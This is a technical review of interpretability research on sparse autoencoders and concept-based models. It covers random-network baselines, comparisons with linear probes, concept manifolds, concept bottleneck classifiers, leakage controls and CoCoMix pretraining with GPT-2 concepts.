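In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on three versions of Pythia models with random weights. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, keeping only the average and spread of each weight matrix. In the second, they also kept the trained vector for each token. The third was the original model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same token never produced the same input twice.

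The experiments used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent from its top examples. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to predict whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

In the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one, and only the noise control fell to near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the random networks' activations about as well as the trained network's. In the smallest models, the trained network had a clearer advantage.

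A likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network preserves this sparsity, and may add to it, so that an SAE can recover properties of the input. This would also explain the features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia before training.

In the random networks, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a latent for a single word is easy to describe. A high score is therefore evidence that people can name a latent, but not that the network learned the concept. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines as a routine check, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*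 (2026) also uses them.

### Simple methods that use labels

If SAE latents match the concepts in a network, they should be good at detecting and changing those concepts. Two large comparisons from 2025 tested this, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) summarise both in *Position*.

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B and another on the SAE latents of those activations. The latents gave no advantage overall, even when examples were few, labels were noisy or one answer was much more common than the other. An SAE can't add information, because it computes its latents from the activations. It could still have made the relevant information easier to find from a few examples, so the lack of advantage with little data is evidence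 against it.

In the other comparison, AxBench, Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and texts written to contain or omit them. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than SAEs did. Wu and colleagues also tried to make the model bring a given concept into its answers by amplifying the latent that best predicted the concept. Fine-tuning the model and instructing it in the prompt both worked better.

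Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority, after its own SAEs did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests. The team continued some work on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

These tests provide only indirect evidence about the network. Prompting can outperform a latent even when the latent corresponds to a real concept, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The detection results are more relevant. A probe fitted to labels finds a direction for the concept that the labels define, whereas an SAE may have divided the same information differently among its latents.

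Peng and colleagues reply that both comparisons start from a concept someone has already chosen, and that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. They cite Movva and colleagues, who used SAEs to find concepts that predict how many readers click on a headline or the party of a speaker in Congress. The concepts included "protests or actions of dissent" and criticism of Congress for inaction. A researcher may understand such a concept without having thought to test it. Logistic regression and prompting need the concept as an input, so they can't produce a list of concepts to test.

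For this use, a dictionary doesn't have to be unique. If a researcher uses an SAE to form the hypothesis that protest makes headlines popular, they can test it on new headlines, even if another seed would have led to a different hypothesis. A claim that the network itself computes with a concept of protest needs further evidence, such as the effect of removing that concept. The reply also leaves open whether SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Clustering and ICA can also find concepts that nobody specified beforehand, so they are a fairer comparison than methods that need the concept in advance.

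### Concepts that curve

The values of some concepts form a curve or a surface, called a manifold. GPT-2, for example, arranges the weekdays in a circle. Bhalla and colleagues found manifolds for other concepts, including age, temperature, years and colours, at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation step by step from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

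A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a few latents span the plane that contains the circle and together represent every point on it. Alternatively, each latent can cover only part of the circle, as tiles cover a floor. In a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, many overlapping latents respond to each point and no small group accounts for the whole circle.

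The first test used synthetic data with 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, a few of which were present in each vector. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and redundant latents fired for each point when more were active.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama's activations and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured the shapes compactly, since rebuilding a shape took many more latents than it had dimensions, which is the pattern of dilution. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some latents that each fired on a particular last digit and others that indicated the decade. Someone who looked at a single last-digit latent would describe it as, for example, "years ending in 7" and miss that the network places the years along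 a continuous curve.

To recover whole shapes, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by how often they fire together or exclude each other, after correcting for how often each fires overall. This found temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a scale nobody had looked for, the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed, because latents that cover neighbouring parts of a shape needn't point the same way. That comparison covered only three shapes with three latents each, and the authors describe grouping by firing patterns as a workaround that depends on how well the SAE has divided the shape.

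They suggest that different seeds produce different dictionaries because a shape has many equally good tilings. Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic results support this, but the unstable latents they found in language models mostly respond to rare surface details. Those details don't look like pieces of a temperature scale, so tiling probably accounts for only part of the instability.

Order is another thing that a flat dictionary represents awkwardly. If "actor" and "chef" each have one direction, then "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" have the same sum. An SAE can use separate latents for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", but nothing connects them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks combine a vector f for the word with a vector r for its role, by multiplying every entry of one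 with every entry of the other:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … .

They specified the roles by hand and fitted such sums, followed by a linear map, to the activations for short sentences of fixed form. The fit explained over 90% of the variance in models built to produce sentence embeddings and over 60% in ordinary language models. They then constructed linear probes and SAEs from the fitted sums, and these performed about as well as trained ones. A working SAE is therefore compatible with more than one account of the network, including one in which words and roles are the basic units and the latents are combinations of them.

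### Agreement across models

Some networks seem to have learned the same concepts independently, which is evidence that the structure belongs to the network. If models with different architectures and training objectives share a dictionary, its contents are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on three image models, ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. They first mapped the models' activation vectors to the same length with fixed random matrices. A shared encoder then computed the strength of each latent, and a learned gate split that strength between a dictionary shared by all three models and a private one for each model. The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, compared with 60% when the private dictionaries were included.

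This agreement is partly a product of training. One term in the loss rewards the encoder for giving different models the same active latents on the same image, and another rewards good reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone. Earlier cross-model SAEs were also trained for agreement, for example by requiring one model's code to rebuild another model's activations. The results show that a common code is possible, which would be hard if the models had nothing in common. They leave open whether dictionaries learned from each model separately would match.

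A better test uses a model that played no part in training the dictionary. Zhu and Luo report that the shared dictionary also reconstructed activations from CLIP, with an error 50% lower than predicting the average would give. The strength of this evidence depends on how well a dictionary of random directions would do, because a large enough set of directions can approximate almost any vector.

Shared settings can also create agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release had started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between the release's SAEs for neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably worked because of the shared seed.

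Agreement can also come from the data. Nava and Wyart traced the geometry of "animal" and "dog" to how often words occur together, and any model trained on similar text will encounter those statistics. The networks did learn this kind of structure, and it isn't an artefact of the method, but it may describe the text more than it describes how the networks compute.

SAE directions can also be compared with concepts that people have labeled. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, check whether an SAE trained on an image model can rebuild the concept directions of a supervised bottleneck by adding up its own directions with non-negative weights. They don't expect a full match, since people label only some of the concepts a network may have. But if an SAE can't rebuild any of the expected concepts, they see reason to doubt its other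 features.

The test works only if the sum uses few directions. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, like those for red, green and blue, can be summed to give any vector in that plane, so they would appear to contain any labelled concept in it. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measure how many SAE directions each concept needs, and report that the match is best at an intermediate level of sparsity.

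### Building from an unstable dictionary

A designer who builds a discovered dictionary into a new network also builds in the effects of one particular training run. By Paulo and Belrose's measure, another seed would have replaced about 70% of the units in the Llama dictionary, so such a dictionary is a weak guide to the original network's structure. Classifiers built on the dictionaries from the two seeds could be equally accurate, since both dictionaries preserve much the same information, but their explanations for the same prediction could still differ.

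Designers can reduce the problem by training several SAEs and keeping the latents that recur, but this favours common concepts and may drop a rare one that matters for the task. Where only a subspace recurs, they can treat it as one multidimensional unit, such as a position on the colour surface, although this is harder to name and edit than a single number. They can also build the same classifier on random directions in the same activation space. If this classifier performs as well, the discovered concepts are not responsible for the accuracy.

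The recovered structure may still be useful for designing a network even if it describes the original one poorly. A concept layer has to carry the information the task needs in units that people can understand and change. More than one set of units may do that, including units that the original network didn't use.

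## Replacing a classifier with discovered concepts or a discovered hierarchy

The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights per class and scores each class by the inner product of that class's row with the activation vector. This layer is the easiest part of a network to replace. A designer can keep everything below it, express the activation vector in terms of discovered concepts, and train a new last layer on the strengths of those concepts. Each class score is then a sum with one term per concept, so a person can see which concepts contributed most.

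### Naming the latents of an image model

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier on CLIP. CLIP is an OpenAI model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

They first trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on the vectors that CLIP computes for a large collection of web images. For the smallest CLIP they tested, the vectors had 1,024 entries and the SAE had 8,192 latents.

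They then named the latents automatically. They used CLIP's text encoder to turn each of the 20,000 most common English words into a vector, and assigned each latent the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the latent's dictionary direction. The comparison works because CLIP puts images and text in the same space.

Finally, they trained a linear classifier on the latents for each dataset. The score of class k is

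score_k = Σⱼ w_kj zⱼ,

where zⱼ is the strength of latent j, and an L1 penalty can push the weights w_kj towards zero. The SAE and the names stay the same for every dataset. When the classifier labelled two photographs "junkyard", for example, the largest contribution to both came from "corrosion". The second largest was "car" for one and "tractor" for the other, which matched what the photographs showed.

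The calculation doesn't use the names, and their quality depends on the word list. Two latents for different kinds of bridge were both named "bridge". When Rao and colleagues removed that word from the list, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", and when they added more specific terms, the names became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". In a small survey of 22 people, the images that most activated a latent had more in common than those that most activated one of CLIP's own neurons. Latents whose direction was far from any word were less coherent.

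The new classifier was nearly as accurate as an ordinary linear classifier on the CLIP vectors. But Rao and colleagues selected the classifiers by accuracy, from settings that included one with no penalty on the weights, so the most accurate classifier may not be the easiest to read. They also report that sparser versions needed very few concepts to reach 90% of a class score and were slightly less accurate.

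### How many concepts a decision uses

Sparse weights limit how many concepts each class uses, but a decision compares all the classes. With 1,000 classes using ten concepts each, the comparison can easily involve every concept in the dictionary. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* addresses this with the unsupervised concept bottleneck model (UCBM), which selects concepts separately for each image.

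UCBM finds its concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation of a trained classifier's activations. It measures how similar an image's activation vector is to each concept direction, then passes the similarity sⱼ through a gate:

πⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − oⱼ).

The threshold oⱼ is learned, and a penalty on the gate's output encourages most concepts to be zero for any one image. A linear classifier then uses the remaining values. Without the gate, an average of 2,999.5 of the 3,000 concepts influenced each decision on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The gate and a related training change reduced that average to 21, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 79.0%.

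In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) filter the concepts before building the classifier. They train an SAE on CLIP vectors and have one language model describe the images that most activate each latent. A second language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts, such as "yellow beak with colored tip", and scores them from 1 to 10, with instructions to mark down features such as an unrelated background. Only candidates that score above 6 remain. A greedy algorithm then selects the concepts whose text vectors together best reconstruct the image vectors.

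For each image, the method expresses the CLIP vector as a weighted sum of these text vectors, using a version of matching pursuit. It discards whatever the sum leaves out and classifies the rebuilt vector x̂ with a linear layer W. If cⱼ is the text vector of concept j, then

W x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ (W cⱼ),

so each concept makes its own contribution to each class score. The SAE's directions have no part in this sum. They only helped to produce the descriptions, and a description may fit the latent it came from poorly.

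The table compares the three methods. The first and third start from CLIP, so their "original" accuracy is that of a linear classifier on CLIP vectors. Because the encoders differ, accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy with concepts | Concepts per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.9% | depends on the penalties |
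| Rao and colleagues | Places365 (scenes) | 53.4% | 53.5% | depends on the penalties |
| Rao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 (small images) | 70.3% | 67.5% | depends on the penalties |
| UCBM | ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.0% | 21 of 3,000 |
| UCBM | Places365 | 53.7% | 50.9% | 51 of 1,825 |
| UCBM | CUB (bird species) | 76.7% | 74.6% | 81 of 200 |
| Gong and colleagues | ImageNet | 83.9% | 84.5% | 650 or more |
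| Gong and colleagues | CUB | 84.5% | 84.8% | 650 or more |
| Gong and colleagues | HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 83.2% | 81.4% | 650 or more |

Gong and colleagues' method lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on average across their 11 datasets. However, their search for the number of concepts per image starts at 650, and the CLIP vectors have only 768 entries. The selected concepts are linearly independent, so there can be at most 768 of them, and a sum that used all 768 would rebuild every vector exactly. The classifier would then be the ordinary linear one in different coordinates. High accuracy is therefore unsurprising with so many concepts, and the three that a user sees as an explanation are a small part of the sum. More encouragingly, accuracy nearly stopped improving at 300 concepts in a separate test on three datasets.

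### Concepts learned together with the task

The methods so far discover concepts first and train the classifier afterwards. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) trains both at once on top of a frozen image encoder. In its Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), a small network for each concept turns the encoder's output into an embedding of 128 numbers. The inner product of this embedding with a learned prototype determines the probability that the concept is present, and the model samples a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise.

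The training objective has three terms. The first rewards rebuilding the image from the embeddings of the active concepts, the second rewards predicting the correct class, and the third keeps each concept's average activity over a batch close to a chosen level. If that level were 20%, applying the third term to single images would push every concept towards a 20% probability on every image. Averaging over a batch lets a concept be almost certainly present in a fifth of the images and almost certainly absent from the rest.

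With only 30 concepts for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, LCBM reached 57.8% accuracy, about the same as an ordinary network trained end to end (57.6%). The best of the other concept models reached 43.1%. De Santis and colleagues report that LCBM loses at most 1–2% accuracy compared with ordinary networks, but in their own results on bird species it reached 60.5% and the ordinary network 68.0%.

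Some of the concepts match human ones closely. When trained to add two handwritten digits, the model learned concepts for the individual digits, although its only labels were the sums. Others are looser, such as objects on a white background. One image of a turtle activated a concept for trucks, which then counted against the class "turtle".

LCBM gets its accuracy partly by letting the weights vary. The score of a class is still a sum over active concepts, but a neural network computes each weight from the concept's embedding, separately for every image. If a single concept were active on every image, its embedding could carry 128 numbers about the image, and the weight networks could turn them directly into class scores. LCBM would then be an ordinary classifier with one meaningless concept. The digit concepts show that training doesn't always produce this result, but the accuracy figures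 alone can't rule it out.

### Concepts the dictionary missed

A discovered dictionary may also lack concepts that a task needs. Rao and colleagues found no detailed concepts such as parts of a bird's body, which they attribute to the size and type of their training images. Gong and colleagues later measured the effect on classifying bird species with the same version of CLIP. The *Discover-then-Name* classifier reached 68.4%, compared with 72.1% for an ordinary linear classifier.

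In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on CLIP activations for ImageNet. An automatic method assigned each latent the best-matching concept from a list. For two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, 27% and 45% of the concepts were not assigned to any latent. These figures may overstate the gaps, because each latent gets only one concept, so a concept can be left out when a similar one matches better.

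They also scored each latent on how well its activity matched the concept it was named after, and on whether activating it made LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, name that concept when shown a blank white image. About 19% of the latents scored above average on both. Because the cut-off is the average, a better SAE would not necessarily have a higher percentage.

The concept bottleneck SAE keeps the 30,000 latents with the best combined scores, deletes the rest, and adds a unit for each missing concept on the user's list. Another CLIP model estimates how strongly each concept is present in each training image, so the images need no labels. The new units are trained to match these estimates and to restore what the deleted latents contributed to the reconstruction. The reconstruction is also fed back into the new units, and a further loss penalizes any change in the concepts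 they detect.

| Units, tested with LLaVA | Match with name | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Latents kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete new SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The new SAE scores higher than the original mainly because the weak latents were removed. Kulkarni and colleagues selected latents with the same kinds of score they later used for evaluation, so the improvement among the retained latents is largely a result of selection. The added units matched their names better than the retained latents did but steered the model slightly less well. The study tested steering, not classification, so it doesn't show whether the added concepts would close the gap on bird species. These concepts also come from a person's list, so the method is a compromise between discovery and the classic bottleneck.

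### A tree in place of the last layer

Neural-backed decision trees, which Wan and colleagues introduced in 2020, put a discovered hierarchy into the classifier. Wan and colleagues take each class's row of weights from the last layer, scale the rows to the same length and merge them into a tree by agglomerative clustering. Each leaf is a class, and each inner node gets the average of the weight vectors of all the classes below it.

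To classify an image, the tree starts at the root and scores each of the two children by the inner product of its vector with the activation vector h. A softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. The tree can follow the more probable branch at every step, or multiply the probabilities along each path and choose the class with the highest product.

A group's score in the tree is the average of its classes' scores, because its weight vector is the average of theirs. The tree can therefore choose a different class from the network's own last layer. Suppose that the network gives "dog" a score of 6, "cat" 0, "car" 4 and "truck" 4, so its last layer chooses "dog". In the tree, animals score (6 + 0)/2 = 3 and vehicles score 4, so the tree takes the vehicle branch, which rules out "dog". Multiplying the probabilities along each path also favours the vehicles, which get 0.37 each, while "dog"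 gets 0.27.

Wan and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network with an extra loss that penalises the tree for giving the correct class a low probability. After this, the trees came within one percentage point of the original networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet the tree reached 75.3% accuracy, within two points of the original.

Whether the inner nodes were meaningful depended on the network. On CIFAR-10, the first split separated animals from vehicles when the network was accurate, but a weaker network put the frog, the cat and the aeroplane in the same branch. Wan and colleagues proposed names for the nodes by looking up the classes' common ancestors in WordNet, then checked these names on images of classes the network had not trained on. A node that sends most animals one way may still be responding to something animals tend to share in photographs,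 such as a natural background.

Later designs gave the nodes their own content. In the prototype tree that Nauta and colleagues published in 2021, each inner node holds a learned image part, and an image's route through the tree depends on whether it contains something similar. A person can look at the part, but its relevance to the class may still be unclear. The newer classifiers in the table above use flat lists of concepts again. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* suggests extracting concepts from several layers, so that windows and wheels could lead to "car", but leaves this to future work.

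### Leakage and random concepts

Leakage can make a concept classifier accurate even if its concepts are poor, because a concept unit outputs a number rather than just a yes or no. For example, a unit for "black wings" might output 0.9 for crows and 0.8 for blackbirds. Both values indicate black wings, but the classifier can use the difference to distinguish the two species.

Filtering a list of concepts doesn't prevent leakage. Gong and colleagues remove descriptions of backgrounds, but a sum of the remaining text vectors can still rebuild most of the CLIP vector. If the CLIP vector encodes the background, the sum has to represent it with descriptions of something else.

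Information can also leak through the choice of active concepts. On ImageNet, UCBM has 21 active concepts out of 3,000. The selection alone could carry up to 177 bits, while identifying one of 1,000 classes takes about 10. So a small number of active concepts makes an explanation shorter but doesn't guarantee that each concept carries only its own meaning.

Random concepts are therefore a necessary control. With a large enough dictionary, they can even match an ordinary linear classifier exactly. Take a random direction u and its opposite −u, and give each a latent that applies a ReLU. For any vector x,

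ReLU(u · x) − ReLU(−u · x) = u · x.

Two latents thus recover the exact projection onto u. Projections onto 1,024 random directions almost certainly determine a vector with 1,024 entries, so 2,048 such latents preserve all the information in it. The *Discover-then-Name* dictionary had four times as many latents. Accuracy close to that of a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary's concepts are good, unless the classifier built on them uses only a few.

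Roth and colleagues found in 2023 that CLIP classified images about as well with random words added to the class names as with GPT-3 descriptions added. Srivastava, Yan and Weng noted in 2024 that bottlenecks with random concepts could match the accuracy of the best concept bottlenecks of the time. They recommend comparing methods at a small fixed number of concepts per class, such as five, where random concepts do much worse.

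Gong and colleagues ran a milder control, drawing concepts at random from their list of sensible descriptions. The concepts chosen by their selection algorithm gave higher accuracy, most clearly when the bottleneck was small. One would expect this pattern if almost any large set of text vectors preserves the information in the image. The control supports their selection algorithm but doesn't test whether the descriptions need to be meaningful.

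### Changing the concepts

Intervening on a concept is a more direct test, because it checks whether changing the concept has the effect its name suggests. Rao and colleagues used bird photographs in which the training images showed land birds only on land and water birds only on water. The test images also included the opposite combinations. They trained a classifier with five concepts per class, including "sparrow", "crow" and "forest" for land birds and "gull", "ducks" and "beach" for water birds. Then they deleted concepts according to whether their names referred to birds.

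| Test images | All ten concepts | Bird concepts only | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

This is good evidence that the names were useful, because a person who had read only the names could have made the classifier rely less on backgrounds. But with only the bird concepts left, the classifier still recognised water birds 20 points less often on land than on water. The "gull" and "ducks" latents probably respond partly to water. Rao and colleagues warn more generally that an SAE inherits the correlations CLIP has learned, and give the example of a "plane" latent that fires on an airport terminal.

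Discovered concepts are harder to correct on a single image than the labelled ones in Koh and colleagues' X-ray model, because nobody defined them and so they have no agreed correct values. De Santis and colleagues therefore tested LCBM by switching concepts to wrong values at random. Accuracy fell on most datasets, so the classifier does depend on its concept units, but randomly changing the units of any layer would probably reduce accuracy too.

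Users can also edit the classifier's weights. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* tried this with GPT-4o on ten ImageNet classes, after people had named all the concepts by hand. In one case, UCBM had mistaken an electric ray for a stingray. GPT-4o received the image, the concepts that contributed most and their weights, and proposed new weights. The changes were often so large that they caused errors on other images, so the researchers scaled them down. They chose the scale using the test images, so the successful corrections are a best case.

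### When human concepts and the network's concepts conflict

An SAE may find a concept that matters for the task but is missing from the designer's list of human concepts. The new concept may simply add information, or it may contradict what people believe about the concepts they already have, which Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues call *Concept frustration* (2026).

Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes positions by their distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But if the traveller goes underground, both distances can shrink. The missing concept, depth, explains why the two known concepts don't always change in opposite directions.

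To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues train three models on the same activations: an ordinary classifier, a bottleneck with the human concepts, and an SAE. They then compare the concept directions from the bottleneck with the SAE's dictionary. Let Z be the similarity between two human concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to a discovered direction. The three are frustrated if

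sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁S₂).

For example, if both human concepts are similar to the discovered direction, S₁S₂ is positive and they should be similar to each other. If the two concepts are opposed to each other, Z is negative and the triple counts as frustrated. The degree of frustration is the size of S₁S₂ for the worst discovered direction, averaged over all pairs of human concepts.

The similarities depend on the task. Parisini and colleagues replace the usual inner product qᵀd with qᵀFd, where F is the average of the matrix p(1 − p)ggᵀ over activations near the decision boundary. At each activation, p is the ordinary classifier's predicted probability and g is the gradient of its score. Two directions are then similar only if moving along them affects the prediction in similar ways.

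Parisini and colleagues tested this on simulated positions in a round world and a flat one. The task was to predict whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. In 50 simulations of each world, the frustration score was higher in the round world (p = 0.005), as intended. With ordinary inner products, the score showed no clear difference between the two (p = 0.12). They also report that frustration appeared in language and vision models, and that adding the missing concept to the bottleneck rearranged the directions of the other concepts.

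A high score is a reason to look for a missing concept, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The sign pattern is geometrically ordinary. For example, (1/2, √3/2) and (1/2, −√3/2) have an inner product of −1/2 with each other, but each has an inner product of 1/2 with (1, 0). Whether the pattern contradicts anything depends on what people expected of the two concepts. The score is also the worst case over the dictionary, so adding latents can raise it but never lower it. Comparing it with scores from random dictionaries of the same size would show how much of it comes from searching for the worst case.

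### The encoder below the concepts

These methods make only the end of the computation readable. In *Discover-then-Name*, the explanation for "junkyard" covers one weighted sum of concepts, but not the many CLIP layers that detected corrosion in the image. If the "plane" latent fires on an airport terminal, the classifier shows how much it contributed, but not what made the encoder activate it. That might have been the building, the runway or a small aircraft in a corner.

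De Santis and colleagues add heat maps that mark the part of an image most relevant to a concept. These maps can show that a concept depends on the sky behind a bridge, but not how the encoder recognised what was there. Neural-backed decision trees go further in one respect, because their fine-tuning can change the encoder. However, the additional loss still trains the network only to predict the correct class, and the layers below the tree are as hard to read as before.

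## Using discovered concepts as training signals

Discovered concepts can shape an encoder's lower layers only if they are used in training, so fitting a concept classifier to a finished encoder doesn't change what those layers learned. The most complete example of using concepts in training is Continuous Concept Mixing (CoCoMix), developed at Meta and presented in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025). During pretraining, a new language model learns to predict SAE latents taken from an existing one.

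### Turning GPT-2's latents into labels

The concepts come from the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Tack and colleagues applied a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, from Gao and colleagues, to the sixth layer. For every token in the new model's training text, GPT-2 and the SAE produce a code z with 32 active latents.

An active latent may have little to do with what comes next. CoCoMix therefore ranks latents by an attribution score, which estimates how much each one affects GPT-2's prediction of the actual next token. If L is GPT-2's loss on that token (minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the token), the score of latent j is

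aⱼ = zⱼ × ∂L/∂zⱼ.

For the text "The best platform for buying tickets is the", a "tickets" latent might have a value of 5, with each extra unit raising the loss by 0.01. A "website" latent might have a value of 1, with each extra unit lowering the loss by 0.6. Multiplying each value by its effect per unit gives scores of 0.05 and −0.6, so the "website" latent has twelve times the influence even though its value is a fifth as large. The score uses the value of zⱼ before the TopK step, so it can also pick out latents that TopK sets to zero.

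The four top-scoring latents become the token's concept labels. As written, the formula gives the highest scores to latents that make the correct token less likely. Selecting the latents that make it more likely requires flipping the sign, and selecting the most influential ones requires taking the absolute value. Either way, the labels depend on the true next token because L does, so predicting them is partly a coarser version of predicting the token itself.

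### Predicting the concepts and inserting them

The new model reads the text as usual up to its fourth layer (in the smallest version) or its sixth. There a linear layer, the prediction head, turns each token's activation vector hₜ into 32,768 scores qₜ, one per GPT-2 latent. The model keeps the largest scores, sets the rest to zero and compresses the result into a single vector as long as hₜ:

ĉₜ = W TopK(qₜ) + b.

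It then inserts this vector into the sequence after the token it belongs to, so the remaining layers process h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂ and so on. The training loss has two parts:

loss = Σₜ [ −log p(xₜ₊₁ | h₁…hₜ, ĉ₁…ĉₜ) + λ × ¼ Σᵢ −log softmax(qₜ)ᵢ ].

Here xₜ₊₁ is the next token, i runs over the four labels, and λ is 0.1. The softmax probabilities add up to 1, so the average in the second part is lowest when the head gives each label a probability of 1/4. That minimum is log 4, or about 1.39.

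CoCoMix passes the token vectors on alongside the concept vectors, so later layers can rely on the token vectors alone and the concepts don't form a bottleneck. In the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8% of the columns of W had a length below 0.01, so those concepts had almost no effect. Leakage is also possible, because the next-token loss also trains the head, through ĉₜ, and may teach it to encode information that isn't part of the GPT-2 concept.

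The evidence that the concepts keep their meaning consists of a few examples. When Tack and colleagues amplified a "website address" concept in both models, the new model completed the sentence about tickets with "website, Ticketmaster.com", and GPT-2 also produced a web address. A "phone" concept worked on this sentence but not on "Latent concept modeling is a", where GPT-2 wrote about Android and the new model wrote about a relational database.

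### Results and cost

Tack and colleagues compared CoCoMix with ordinary next-token training and with knowledge distillation, in which the new model also learns to match GPT-2's probabilities for the next token. All models in the table trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is averaged over three sets of text, and accuracy over five multiple-choice tests of common sense and basic science.

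| Parameters | Training | Perplexity on web text | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | ordinary | 25.3 | 61.8 | 42.7% |
| 69 million | distillation | 25.2 | 58.5 | 42.8% |
| 69 million | CoCoMix | 24.7 | 58.2 | 42.9% |
| 386 million | ordinary | 16.3 | 24.2 | 46.8% |
| 386 million | distillation | 16.4 | 23.4 | 47.0% |
| 386 million | CoCoMix | 15.9 | 21.4 | 47.5% |
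| 1.38 billion | ordinary | 14.3 | 18.6 | 48.7% |
| 1.38 billion | distillation | 14.2 | 18.5 | 49.1% |
| 1.38 billion | CoCoMix | 13.9 | 18.1 | 49.7% |

CoCoMix has the best average in every group, but the accuracy gains are small. At 1.38 billion parameters, 0.6 points of the one-point gain over ordinary training come from WinoGrande, a two-choice test on which the ordinary model scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. The perplexity results are more consistent, and they also show that a small model's concepts can help a model eleven times its size. Distillation from such a weak teacher can limit the student, and distillation did worse than ordinary training when the researchers switched to mathematical text.

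In a longer run on 200 billion tokens, the 1.38-billion-parameter CoCoMix model matched the ordinary model's perplexity with about 43 billion (21.5%) fewer tokens, but each token took more compute to process. The concept vectors enter at the sixth of 24 layers, so the other 18 layers handle two positions per token, for a total of 42 layer passes per token compared with the ordinary model's 24. The ordinary model was about 3% wider, to equalise the number of parameters, so each of its passes takes about 7% more compute. By this rough estimate, CoCoMix uses 1.6 times the compute per token and about 1.3 times the compute to reach the same perplexity, not counting the compute for running GPT-2 to get the labels.

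The overhead was smaller in the smallest model, where the ordinary network was much wider than its CoCoMix counterpart. An unofficial online summary of *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* gives the overhead as 17%.

### Which part helps

CoCoMix gives the model a new task, information from GPT-2 and extra positions to compute with. Tack and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these three changes in 69-million-parameter models.

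Training the model to predict concepts, without inserting their vectors, lowered perplexity modestly. Inserting the vectors without this training had little effect, although it added parameters. Doing both worked best. Adding the concept vector to the token's own vector, which creates no extra positions, beat ordinary training but did less well than inserting it as a separate position.

The extra positions probably explain part of the gain. To measure their effect, the researchers inserted pause tokens, which are learned vectors with no assigned content, at the same layer. According to the same summary, perplexity fell from 25.3 in the ordinary model to 25.1 with pause tokens and 24.7 with CoCoMix. On these figures, the extra positions alone give a third of the improvement. The share could be different at 1.38 billion parameters, where the extra positions pass through three quarters of the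 layers instead of half.

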